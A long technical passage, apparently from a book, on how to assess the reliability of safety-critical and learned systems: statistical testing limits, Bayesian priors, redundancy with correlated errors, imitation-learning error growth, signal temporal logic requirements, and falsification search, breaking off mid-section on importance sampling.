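Failure-free testing can prove more about a slow system if a computer can run the tests quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, a target that would take over a million years to test in real time takes about 32 years. A sepsis alarm is one such system, because it scores patients hourly and a computer can replay old records quickly. Testing for a rate of one failure in ten million scores would take only 35 days of computing, but the hospital would need 30 million hours of patient records with the right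 answer attached to each hour. A replay also leaves out how doctors react to the alarm. In practice, diagnostic tools rarely need such low failure rates. An alarm that misses one case in five is far from ultra-reliable, and 300 independent cases without an error would support a claim that the error rate is under 1%.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, recommends statistical testing most strongly at the highest integrity level, even though it states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

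### What learned components do to the premises

Retraining can change any part of a network's behaviour, so on a strict view the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero. On that view, a team loses its earlier evidence that a detector is safe each time it retrains the detector. This is hard to avoid in "open worlds", where a system will meet objects or diseases that nobody anticipated, because the National Academies consider continual retraining a requirement there.

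The trials are rarely independent either. If the detector handled all 36,000 of an hour's camera images correctly, the $3/n$ rule would put its error rate below one in 12,000. But successive images are nearly identical. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which one failure follows another with probability $r$. When failures are rare, the chance of a clean run in their model is roughly $e^{-np(1-r)}$, and the limit becomes

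$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is 0.99, errors come in bursts that average 100 images, or ten seconds. The 36,000 images are then equivalent to only 360 independent ones, and the limit rises to one in 120. Counting hours instead of images mostly corrects for this if the bursts are short. It doesn't correct for conditions that last for months, because a test that runs all summer in one workshop samples only one summer and one workshop, however many hours it lasts.

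If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long run without failures can also reduce confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% sure beforehand that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, the least confidence the assessor can justify rises at first and then falls. Even a good system should fail eventually, so a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are all easy or that failures are going unnoticed. Confidence does not fall if the assessor allows that the software might be perfect, but it may still level off. With 70% prior belief in perfection and a 10% suspicion that failures cluster, it never exceeds about 87.5%. Allowing for perfection is reasonable for a short piece of logic that engineers can check completely, but it is hard to see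 who could justify it for a network that reads camera images.

Distribution shift undermines the premise that tests resemble real use, and a simple inequality shows by how much. Let $R$ be the largest ratio between how often a condition occurs in use and how often it occurred in testing. If the system behaves the same way in each condition, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le R \, p_{\text{test}} \le \frac{3R}{n}$$

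Suppose shiny gloves appear in 0.1% of test hours, and the factory then changes supplier so that they appear in 5% of working hours. $R$ is now 50, so 30 million hours of failure-free testing support no stronger a claim than 600,000 hours would under matching conditions. If a condition never came up in testing, $R$ is infinite and the test record supports no limit on the failure rate. In a closed loop, the controller can also raise $R$ through its own actions. For example, a retrained arm that moves along new paths will see people from angles that never arose with the old version.

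### Bringing in other evidence

In reply to the premise of no other evidence, an assessor can point to design reviews, simulation and experience with similar systems. A full Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a clean test of $n$ trials, Zhao and colleagues prove that the confidence in a limit $p$, which must be weaker than $\epsilon$, is at least

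$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The formula corresponds to a cautious assessor who divides belief between the system exactly meeting its goal and its being only just worse than the limit, which would make it as hard as possible to catch.

Their example is a self-driving car that should be at least as safe as a human driver, at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its makers aimed to make it a hundred times safer than that. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who was 90% sure before testing that the makers had met their goal would need 69 million, but one who was 10% sure would need 476 million. If the robot arm's makers also aimed a hundred times beyond the target, an assessor who was 90% sure they had succeeded could cut the test from 30 million hours to about 7.5 million, or 860 years.

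This large reduction in an infeasible amount of testing comes entirely from the prior. At $\theta = 0.95$ the assessor could claim 95% confidence without testing anything. The result therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the record of similar systems and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That seems reasonable for a hard-wired emergency stop, but for a neural network nobody has a long record of how comparable products performed.

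The method also sets a strict requirement after a failure. After one death, an assessor who initially considered every death rate equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles to claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

The same method can also estimate how much more testing a retrained system needs. Suppose the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough to support the safety claim. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor had a strong belief about how safe the old version was, but has only a weaker, relative belief about the new one. If developers retrain a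 detector every month, even the extra testing in the 99% case could be impractical.

Strong priors deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini discussed how often expensive analyses that support tiny accident probabilities turn out to be wrong. The chance of such a mistake can easily account for most of the estimated failure rate. For example, an analysis might put the rate at one failure per billion hours, but have a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the true rate is one per 100,000 hours. The average rate is then about one per ten million hours, nearly all of it due to the 1% chance of error.

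### Hours from machines already in use

Another option is to count customers' use of the machines as testing. IEC 61508 uses the term "proven in use" for components with a long enough operating history, though *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* warns that judging such histories is problematic. Ten thousand identical robot arms would need only 3,000 hours each to reach 30 million hours, which a factory running two shifts a day would manage within a year. Mass-produced machines could therefore reach this target, however difficult it is to meet in a laboratory.

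However, workers in that first year are exposed to the risk that the evidence is meant to rule out. All the arms must also run the same version of the software in similar conditions, and someone must notice and record every failure. Failures are hard to record when a monitor stops the arm, because nobody sees whether the arm would have hit anyone and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine logs that record that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

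Makers can limit the early risk by releasing a system in stages. After 10,000 failure-free hours, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 100 hours, which may be acceptable with a few machines under supervision. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version by Peter Bishop and colleagues, who use conservative Bayesian bounds to decide how far each stage may go. Staged release never proves the full reliability claim in advance, but it keeps exposure in proportion to the evidence. That seems the most honest way to use operating hours for a system that keeps changing.

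### Dividing the target between two channels

Engineers can also split a demanding target between redundant channels. Suppose the arm must hit someone no more than once in ten million reaches, and it hits someone only if two detectors both miss the person. If the detectors fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so each can fail once in about 3,200 reaches. Supporting that figure would take about 9,500 failure-free reaches for each detector, compared with 30 million if the arm relied on a single detector.

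This argument holds only if the channels fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed why tests cannot establish independence at these levels of reliability. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million. If they were independent, they would fail together only once in ten billion hours. A test lasting a century would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the channels were independent when joint failures were a thousand times more frequent than they believed. To rule this out, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which requires the test they were trying to avoid.

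Separate development doesn't guarantee independence, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose a grey glove against a grey bench appears in three reaches out of 1,000. Each detector misses a tenth of those reaches and nothing else, so each fails on 3 reaches in 10,000. Multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 9 in 100 million. But both face the grey glove at the same moment, so the true joint rate is $0.003 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 3 in 100,000, which is over 300 times higher. In general, if $d(x)$ is the chance that a detector fails on input $x$,

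$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard.

In the best-known experiment, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the maker of the agent did not eliminate the shared failures, and most of the shared faults came from one geometrical mistake.

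Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting is good at correcting for a single outlier. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, almost exactly the number expected from the shared mistake.

Those programs were conventional code written by AI. Learned components have a further reason to fail together, because their developers often train them on overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different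 companies, so two excellent models may be less diverse than two mediocre ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal knowledge. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Weak models among the voters probably explain part of that gap, but the models also shared errors, picking the same wrong option 87% of the time when they failed on a question.

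Object detectors are closer to the robot arm's case. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. Two closely related detectors were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, and at least one was wrong on 23.2%. Their separate error rates add up to the sum of those figures, 37.7%, so independent errors would have coincided on at most 3.6% of objects. The real overlap was four times that, and it was still about 1.8 times for the most complementary pair, which had quite different designs. Adding more detectors also had limits, since five different models with one camera were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. One model with five cameras did worse, at 9.7%.

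These experiments measured error rates of several per cent, and nobody knows how much overlap there would be at an error rate of one in ten thousand. The sensible default is to credit a second learned detector only with the joint performance the team has measured.

A learned detector is better paired with a channel simple enough that it might contain no design faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that if the complex channel fails with probability $p_A$ on a demand, and the simple one has probability $p_B$ of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most $p_A \times p_B$. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel's logic has a fault does not depend on how hard a particular reach is. A detector that fails on no more than one reach in 10,000, which 30,000 failure-free reaches can support, would meet the target if paired with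 a scanner whose logic has a one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty. The scanner's hardware can also break, and engineers must count that separately. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the scanner's logic is fault-free, the bound on the pair's failure probability rises to one in 100,000, which is 100 times the target.

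## Stating requirements on whole trajectories

A failure rate is hard to interpret without a definition of failure. Failure is easy to define for a single output, since the detector either reports the hand or misses it. But a controller or an alarm produces thousands of outputs in a run, and the run as a whole can fail even when almost all of them are good.

### From single outputs to runs

Small error rates add up. If a controller errs on one step in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

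$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

An arm that takes ten steps a second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. By the same formula, the sepsis alarm's hourly specificity (the share of scores for patients without sepsis that raise no alarm) would have to rise from 99% to about 99.96% to cut the chance of a false alarm over a 120-hour stay from 70% to 5%.

Correlation between steps leaves the average number of errors unchanged but bunches them together. Suppose the alarm still wrongly flags 1% of scores, but a false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring an hour later. The chance of at least one false alarm during the stay falls from 70% to about 12%, but the patients affected get about ten each instead of fewer than two. Bunching is much worse for the person detector if three misses in a row are dangerous. If the detector misses one image in 10,000 and its errors are independent,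 it will miss all three images in a given set one time in a trillion. If a miss has a 90% chance of recurring in the next image, it will miss all three about one time in 12,000.

A run can also fail when no single output is wrong. The trading program's sales can accelerate out of control while every order obeys the volume limit, or the program can fail to finish by the close even though no single order breaks that instruction.

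This arithmetic assumes a constant error rate per step, but in a closed loop the rate may rise during the run. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed controllers that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Such a controller trains only on states the expert reached. One mistake can take it into a state that no recording contains, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps, compared with $T\epsilon$ if mistakes had no after-effects.

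The intuition in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) is that the controller makes its first error at some step $t$ and does not recover for the rest of the run. If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000 and a run has 1,000 steps, such a controller makes about 48 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 if errors had no after-effects.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. Developers let the learned controller run, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain. The controller's total penalty over a run then exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the controller's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to that penalty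 if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a robot arm, $u$ is small if a wrong action only moves the arm slightly off its path, and large if it can pin someone's hand.

Later work improves on the quadratic result under certain conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies controllers trained with the logarithmic loss, a common way to score predictions during training. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state and one network handles every step, the number of demonstrations the controller needs grows only in proportion to the length of the run. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's relative performance did not worsen with longer runs. This result is more useful to developers than to assessors, because it assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour, and Ross and Bagnell's bound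 remains the best available for someone who knows only the error rate per step.

Robot arms can also do worse than the quadratic bound suggests, because they choose speeds and angles from a continuous range and never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert can have a much larger error in use than on the training data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the machine naturally damps out disturbances.

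Many developers use action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the network predicts again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, for machines that damp out disturbances, fairly short chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially. Researchers still disagree about why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that controllers that choose a new action at every step, but use older observations, perform about as well as those that use chunking. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into robots' actions and found that neither finishing the chunk nor replanning reliably shrank them. Chunking also has a drawback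 near people, since an arm committed to eight actions at ten a second cannot react for 0.8 seconds.

Nobody can yet calculate how often runs will fail from the error rate per step alone, so assessors have to judge the runs themselves.

### What a finite record can settle

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the arm touching a worker. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the arm finishing the part. (Safety in this sense covers any forbidden event, harmful or not.) Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let $P$ be the set of infinite runs that meet the requirement. It is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ goes irreparably wrong at some step $i$, so that no continuation $\beta$ of its first $i$ states could meet the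 requirement:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P$$

It is a liveness property if every finite record $\alpha$ still has some continuation that meets the requirement:

$$\forall \alpha\, \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. Even if the arm has not finished the part after a year, it might still finish tomorrow. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes a further class, guarantee properties, which a finite record can confirm. One example is "the program eventually sells every share", which the last sale confirms. No finite record can confirm or refute "the arm keeps returning to its rest position forever". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, so gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

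Engineers can avoid most inconclusive verdicts by setting a deadline. "Sell every share by the close" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because an unfinished order fails at an identifiable moment, the close. Real runs also end when the market closes or the patient goes home, so a complete record is enough to decide any requirement that refers only to that period. Each verdict covers only one run, so assessors still need statistics or proof for the runs they haven't seen.

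Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety part and a liveness part. A specification that leaves out the liveness part can be useless, since a robot arm with its power off meets a requirement never to hit anyone, and a program that never trades meets a volume limit. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) specifies both parts for a learned spacecraft controller. In its "reach-while-avoid" task, the craft must reach its goal (liveness) and must never enter an unsafe state on the way (safety).

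### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities behave over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as $d \ge 0.5$ for a distance of at least half a metre. Engineers join these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and add three operators with time bounds. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these operators for finite records, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rules for scoring them. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is an early source for such scores.

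| Operator | A run satisfies it when | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always, $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ | The lowest score of $\varphi$ in that period |
| Eventually, $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$ | The highest score of $\varphi$ in that period |
| Until, $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before it | For each possible moment, the lower of $\psi$'s score then and $\varphi$'s lowest score before it; the highest of these counts |

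The score of $d \ge 0.5$ is the margin, $d - 0.5$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. The run meets the requirement if the result is positive and fails it if the result is negative.

Suppose the arm's log gives these distances to the worker during one reach into the 1.2-metre zone:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
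| Distance (metres) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Margin above 0.5 m | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Margin above 1.2 m | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

- $\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}(d \ge 0.5)$, "always stay half a metre away", scores 0.1, the lowest margin in the third row. The average distance, 1.07 metres, would have looked comfortable.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[0.6,1]}(d \ge 1.2)$, "the worker is outside the zone at some point between 0.6 and 1 second", scores 0.2. With a deadline of 0.8 seconds it would score −0.2, and the run would fail.
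- $(d \ge 0.5)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0.2,1]}\,(d \ge 1.2)$, "stay half a metre away until the worker is back outside", scores 0.1. The worker gets out only at 1 second, with a margin of 0.2, and the lowest earlier margin was 0.1. If the period began at 0 instead of 0.2, the run would score 0.3, because the worker starts outside the zone and meets the condition before reaching in.

A score of 0.1 for the "always" requirement means that the verdict would still hold if every reading were wrong by up to 10 centimetres. If the detector's distances can be off by 15 centimetres, the run may have broken the rule. The log can also miss what happens between readings. A hand moving at two metres a second could have come within 0.5 metres of a stationary arm between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, which would leave no margin. And if the log holds only the detector's own estimates, the run will look safe whenever the detector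 misses the hand. Bollig points out more generally that an observer cannot detect a fault if faulty and fault-free runs produce the same observations.

The score has other weaknesses. It depends only on the worst moment, so a run that touches 0.6 metres once scores the same as one that stays there all day. When a formula combines distances with speeds, the score also depends on how engineers scale metres against metres per second. Halder and colleagues list dozens of alternatives that average over time or measure how late an event was. Still, a number is more useful than a yes or no, partly because search tools can use it to find runs that nearly fail.

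### A share order and a sepsis alarm

For the order to sell two million shares, let $q$ be the program's sales over the last five minutes, $V$ the market's volume over the same period and $R$ the number of shares left to sell. With time in minutes and a session of six and a half hours, one possible requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,390]}\,(q \le 0.1V \,\wedge\, q \le 60{,}000)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,390]}\,(R \le 0)$$

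The first limit is the rule that caps sales at a tenth of trading volume. Runaway selling can obey that rule, so the second limit is a fixed ceiling, a little over twice the steady pace of about 26,000 shares per five minutes. The last part requires the program to finish by the close.

For the sepsis alarm, a natural requirement is that whenever sepsis begins, the alarm has already sounded between one and four hours earlier. STL has operators that look backwards, and with $\mathbf{O}$ for "once in the past" and time in hours, this becomes

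$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{onset} \Rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[1,4]}\,\text{alert})$$

A patient who arrives with sepsis breaks this rule before the alarm could sound, so the hospital must exclude such patients or write a separate rule for them. Assessors can check the rule only afterwards, because the definition of onset depends on later cultures and antibiotics. No existing alarm satisfies the rule for every patient, so a realistic target is to apply it to each patient's stay and require that, say, at least 80% of stays with sepsis satisfy it.

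The alarm also needs a limit on false alerts, which is harder to write. According to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), ordinary STL cannot express the total time a condition holds within a period. The paper adds an operator that compares this total with a threshold. A hospital could then require that the alarm flag a patient without sepsis for no more than two hours in any 24 hours.

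### Requirements that resist formalisation

Some requirements have no agreed formula. A manufacturer may want a robot arm that doesn't startle people, and a client may want a trading program that sells "without disturbing the market". Engineers can write substitutes, such as limits on acceleration near a person or on the price fall after each sale. A controller may satisfy the substitute and still startle people, and this is especially likely when developers train a learned controller to maximise the robustness score. The substitute is worth checking automatically, but only trials with workers can show whether an arm that satisfies it avoids startling them.

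Translation causes errors even when the intention is clear. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six general-purpose language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, into an older logic related to STL that handles true-or-false statements instead of measurements. The models' first attempts were right between 63% and 83% of the time. A requirement's length affected accuracy less than its structure. A short rule that allowed manual override except under two conditions had one of the worst results, with only 17% of attempts correct.

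The typical mistake was to write the exception as an "if". For the arm, "the arm may move fast except when a worker is in the zone" would become "if no worker is in the zone, the arm may move fast". The second sentence puts no limit on the arm when a worker is present, so a dangerous run satisfies it. In all, 23 formulas could be true of a run that broke the original requirement. This is the worst kind of error for an assessor, because the check keeps passing. One defence is to test each formula on a few invented runs that should fail.

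Translating requirements into STL is harder because the formulas also need numbers, units and time bounds. Ye and colleagues built a test in which 73% of the items require a calculation, such as converting "10,000 ft" to 3,048 metres. They compared three systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and their own small specialised model. People judged 100 translations from English and 100 from Chinese for each system, and accepted between 49% and 53%.

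Sometimes a sentence has several correct readings. "The arm must slow down when a worker is in the zone for two seconds" might mean that the arm may wait two seconds before slowing, or that it must stay slow for two seconds. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT for every legitimate reading of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of the 14 formulas ChatGPT produced matched a legitimate reading, and the main fault was attaching a condition to the wrong time.

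Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replaced free text generation with a small classifier that picks each part of a formula from fixed options. On commands for a mining rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had trained for the task, and its formulas always follow the grammar of the logic. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that a grammatical formula can still mean the wrong thing. Someone who understands both the machine and the logic therefore has to check each formula, and few people understand both. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret STL formulas at all.

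### When rules conflict

Correct rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a program must sell 2 million shares in a day without exceeding a tenth of the volume traded. If only 15 million shares change hands, it can sell at most 1.5 million within the limit, so it must either break the limit or leave 500,000 unsold. The formula for the order is false in both cases, so it doesn't help the program choose between them.

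One solution is to rank the rules strictly. Halder and colleagues use the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above everything else, and the best path leaves the lane briefly, passes the vehicle and returns. The usual alternative is to weight each rule and add up the violations, but the right weights vary by situation and are hard to tune. A weighted sum could also let the trading program exceed its volume limit if finishing the order had a large enough weight.

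Strict ranking has the opposite fault, since the smallest gain on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. A robot arm might never finish a part because it could always move a centimetre further from the worker. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) deals with this by setting a threshold for each rule and treating all runs whose risk is below it as equally good on that rule, so that lower-ranked rules decide between them.

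In Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, two rules may also be equally important or not comparable. Run A is at least as good as run B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly, A does better on some rule of higher priority. This definition rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It may also leave two runs with no winner. For example, on a road with a limit of 65 miles an hour where most people drive at 80, both obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic may increase the risk of an accident. Someone still has to rank the rules. For the share order, the firm and its client should do this before the quiet day comes.

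### The retinal reader's trajectory

Although the retinal reader's task ends with one photograph, the trajectory that matters is the patient's path through care, from the photograph to a referral, an appointment and treatment. Suppose the reader detects 90% of patients who need treatment, 70% of those attend their appointment, and the clinic treats 90% of those who attend. Only 57% of the patients who need treatment then get it. Raising the detection rate to 95% would increase this to 60%, while raising attendance to 90% would increase it to 73%.

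With time in days, a requirement on this path might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{positive or unreadable} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{examined})$$

The requirement includes photographs the software cannot grade, because those patients may be as ill as patients with a positive result. A second annual screening would cut a 10% miss rate to 1% if the misses were independent, but it would add nothing if the same unusual feature in a patient's eye misled the software every time. If a patient moves to another clinic within the 60 days, the first clinic's record ends without an examination, and the verdict stays inconclusive until someone finds out whether one took place.

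## Finding bad trajectories and proving there are none

With a formula for what a run must do, an assessor can check runs that nobody has recorded yet. Showing that a run can break the requirement is easiest, because one example is enough. Estimating how probable such a run is also requires a model of how often each condition occurs. Proving that no such run exists requires equations for the machine as well as for its controller.

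### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a search for a simulated run that breaks the requirement. The engineer supplies a simulator and a list of inputs to vary, such as the speed of the worker's hand and the timing of glare on the lens. Purely random trials would mostly produce ordinary reaches. The robustness score of signal temporal logic, which is negative when a run fails, gives the search a direction. If $\rho$ is the score and $e_t$ the state of the surroundings at time $t$, the task is

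$$\min_{e_1, \ldots, e_T} \; \rho(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

Suppose a simulated reach scores 0.1, meaning the arm stayed 10 centimetres outside its half-metre limit. The program makes the hand slightly faster and keeps the change because the score falls to 0.06. It then delays the glare by a tenth of a second, but undoes that change because the score rises to 0.08. It continues until the score falls below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

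*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools on a shared set of models. In one model, a neural network must hold a levitating magnet at changing heights. Another, with 16 continuous variables, is an F-16's ground-avoidance system, which must keep the aircraft's altitude above zero for 15 seconds. One tool, based on reinforcement learning, was limited to 100 simulations, and two others to 1,500. An organiser checks every failure the teams submit. A failure counts however someone found it, which is a major convenience of falsification.

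The score does not always help. One requirement for a car's gearbox is that it stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The car is either in first gear or not, so the score can hardly show how close a run came to breaking the rule. A tool called ATheNA combines the automatic score with handwritten hints based on a study of each model. For this requirement, it gave the automatic score no weight, and the hints steered the throttle towards 35%, then 0%, then 50%. A detector that reports only "hand" or "no hand" would cause the same difficulty. If it also has a numerical confidence, the search could follow changes in that instead.

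A falsifier may also return a failure that would hardly ever happen, such as a hand moving faster than any human's. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The engineer supplies a probability for each disturbance, and the program tries to solve

$$\max_{e_1, \ldots, e_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(e_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } \rho < 0$$

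The program usually does this by reinforcement learning or tree search. At each step, it chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty, which is larger the further the run stayed from failing.

Suppose the arm hits a worker whose hand moves at a speed seen in one reach in 10,000. It also hits a worker whose hand moves at a speed seen in one reach in 20 if glare spoils three images in a row. Glare does this in one reach in 100, independently of hand speed. The log probabilities are −9.2 for the first collision and −3.0 − 4.6 = −7.6 for the second, so the method returns the second, which is more likely, and engineers can fix it first. The probability of that collision, one in 2,000, is not the arm's failure probability, because other combinations may also end in a collision.

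A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. A failure may lie where the score did not guide the search, or it may need an input that nobody thought to vary. Even the $3/n$ rule does not apply to 1,500 clean simulations, because it requires a random sample of real use, and the program chose these runs deliberately. A clean search is still some evidence if the tool usually finds faults when they exist. A team could measure this by planting faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the tool finds.

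### Where the scenarios come from

Engineers can expand the list of inputs using foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that test self-driving cars this way. TARGET starts from traffic rules in ordinary language. A foundation model translates each rule into a small formal language, and conventional software checks the result, then finds a route and settings that put a simulated car in the situation the rule covers. SAFE starts from accident reports, including sketches of the road. A foundation model extracts who was involved and what caused what, and the system builds simulated versions of the crash. A similar system for the robot arm could use reports of factory injuries to generate a scenario in which a worker drops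 a tool and reaches under the bench for it.

Foundation models can also read documents or recorded runs and suggest requirements that the system seems meant to obey. Zheng and colleagues would treat all such output as hypotheses for other software, and sometimes people, to check. Checking matters more for requirements than for scenarios, because a requirement that is too weak undermines every later search and proof, while a useless scenario only wastes some simulation time.

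### Estimating how often failures happen

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate random runs and count the failures. If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, the estimate has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$ after $n$ runs. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 million runs, or about three years at one run per second.

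Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The program draws disturbances from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the realistic one $p$, and weights each failure by the ratio between them:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \, \frac{p(e^{(i)})}{q(e^{(i)})}$$

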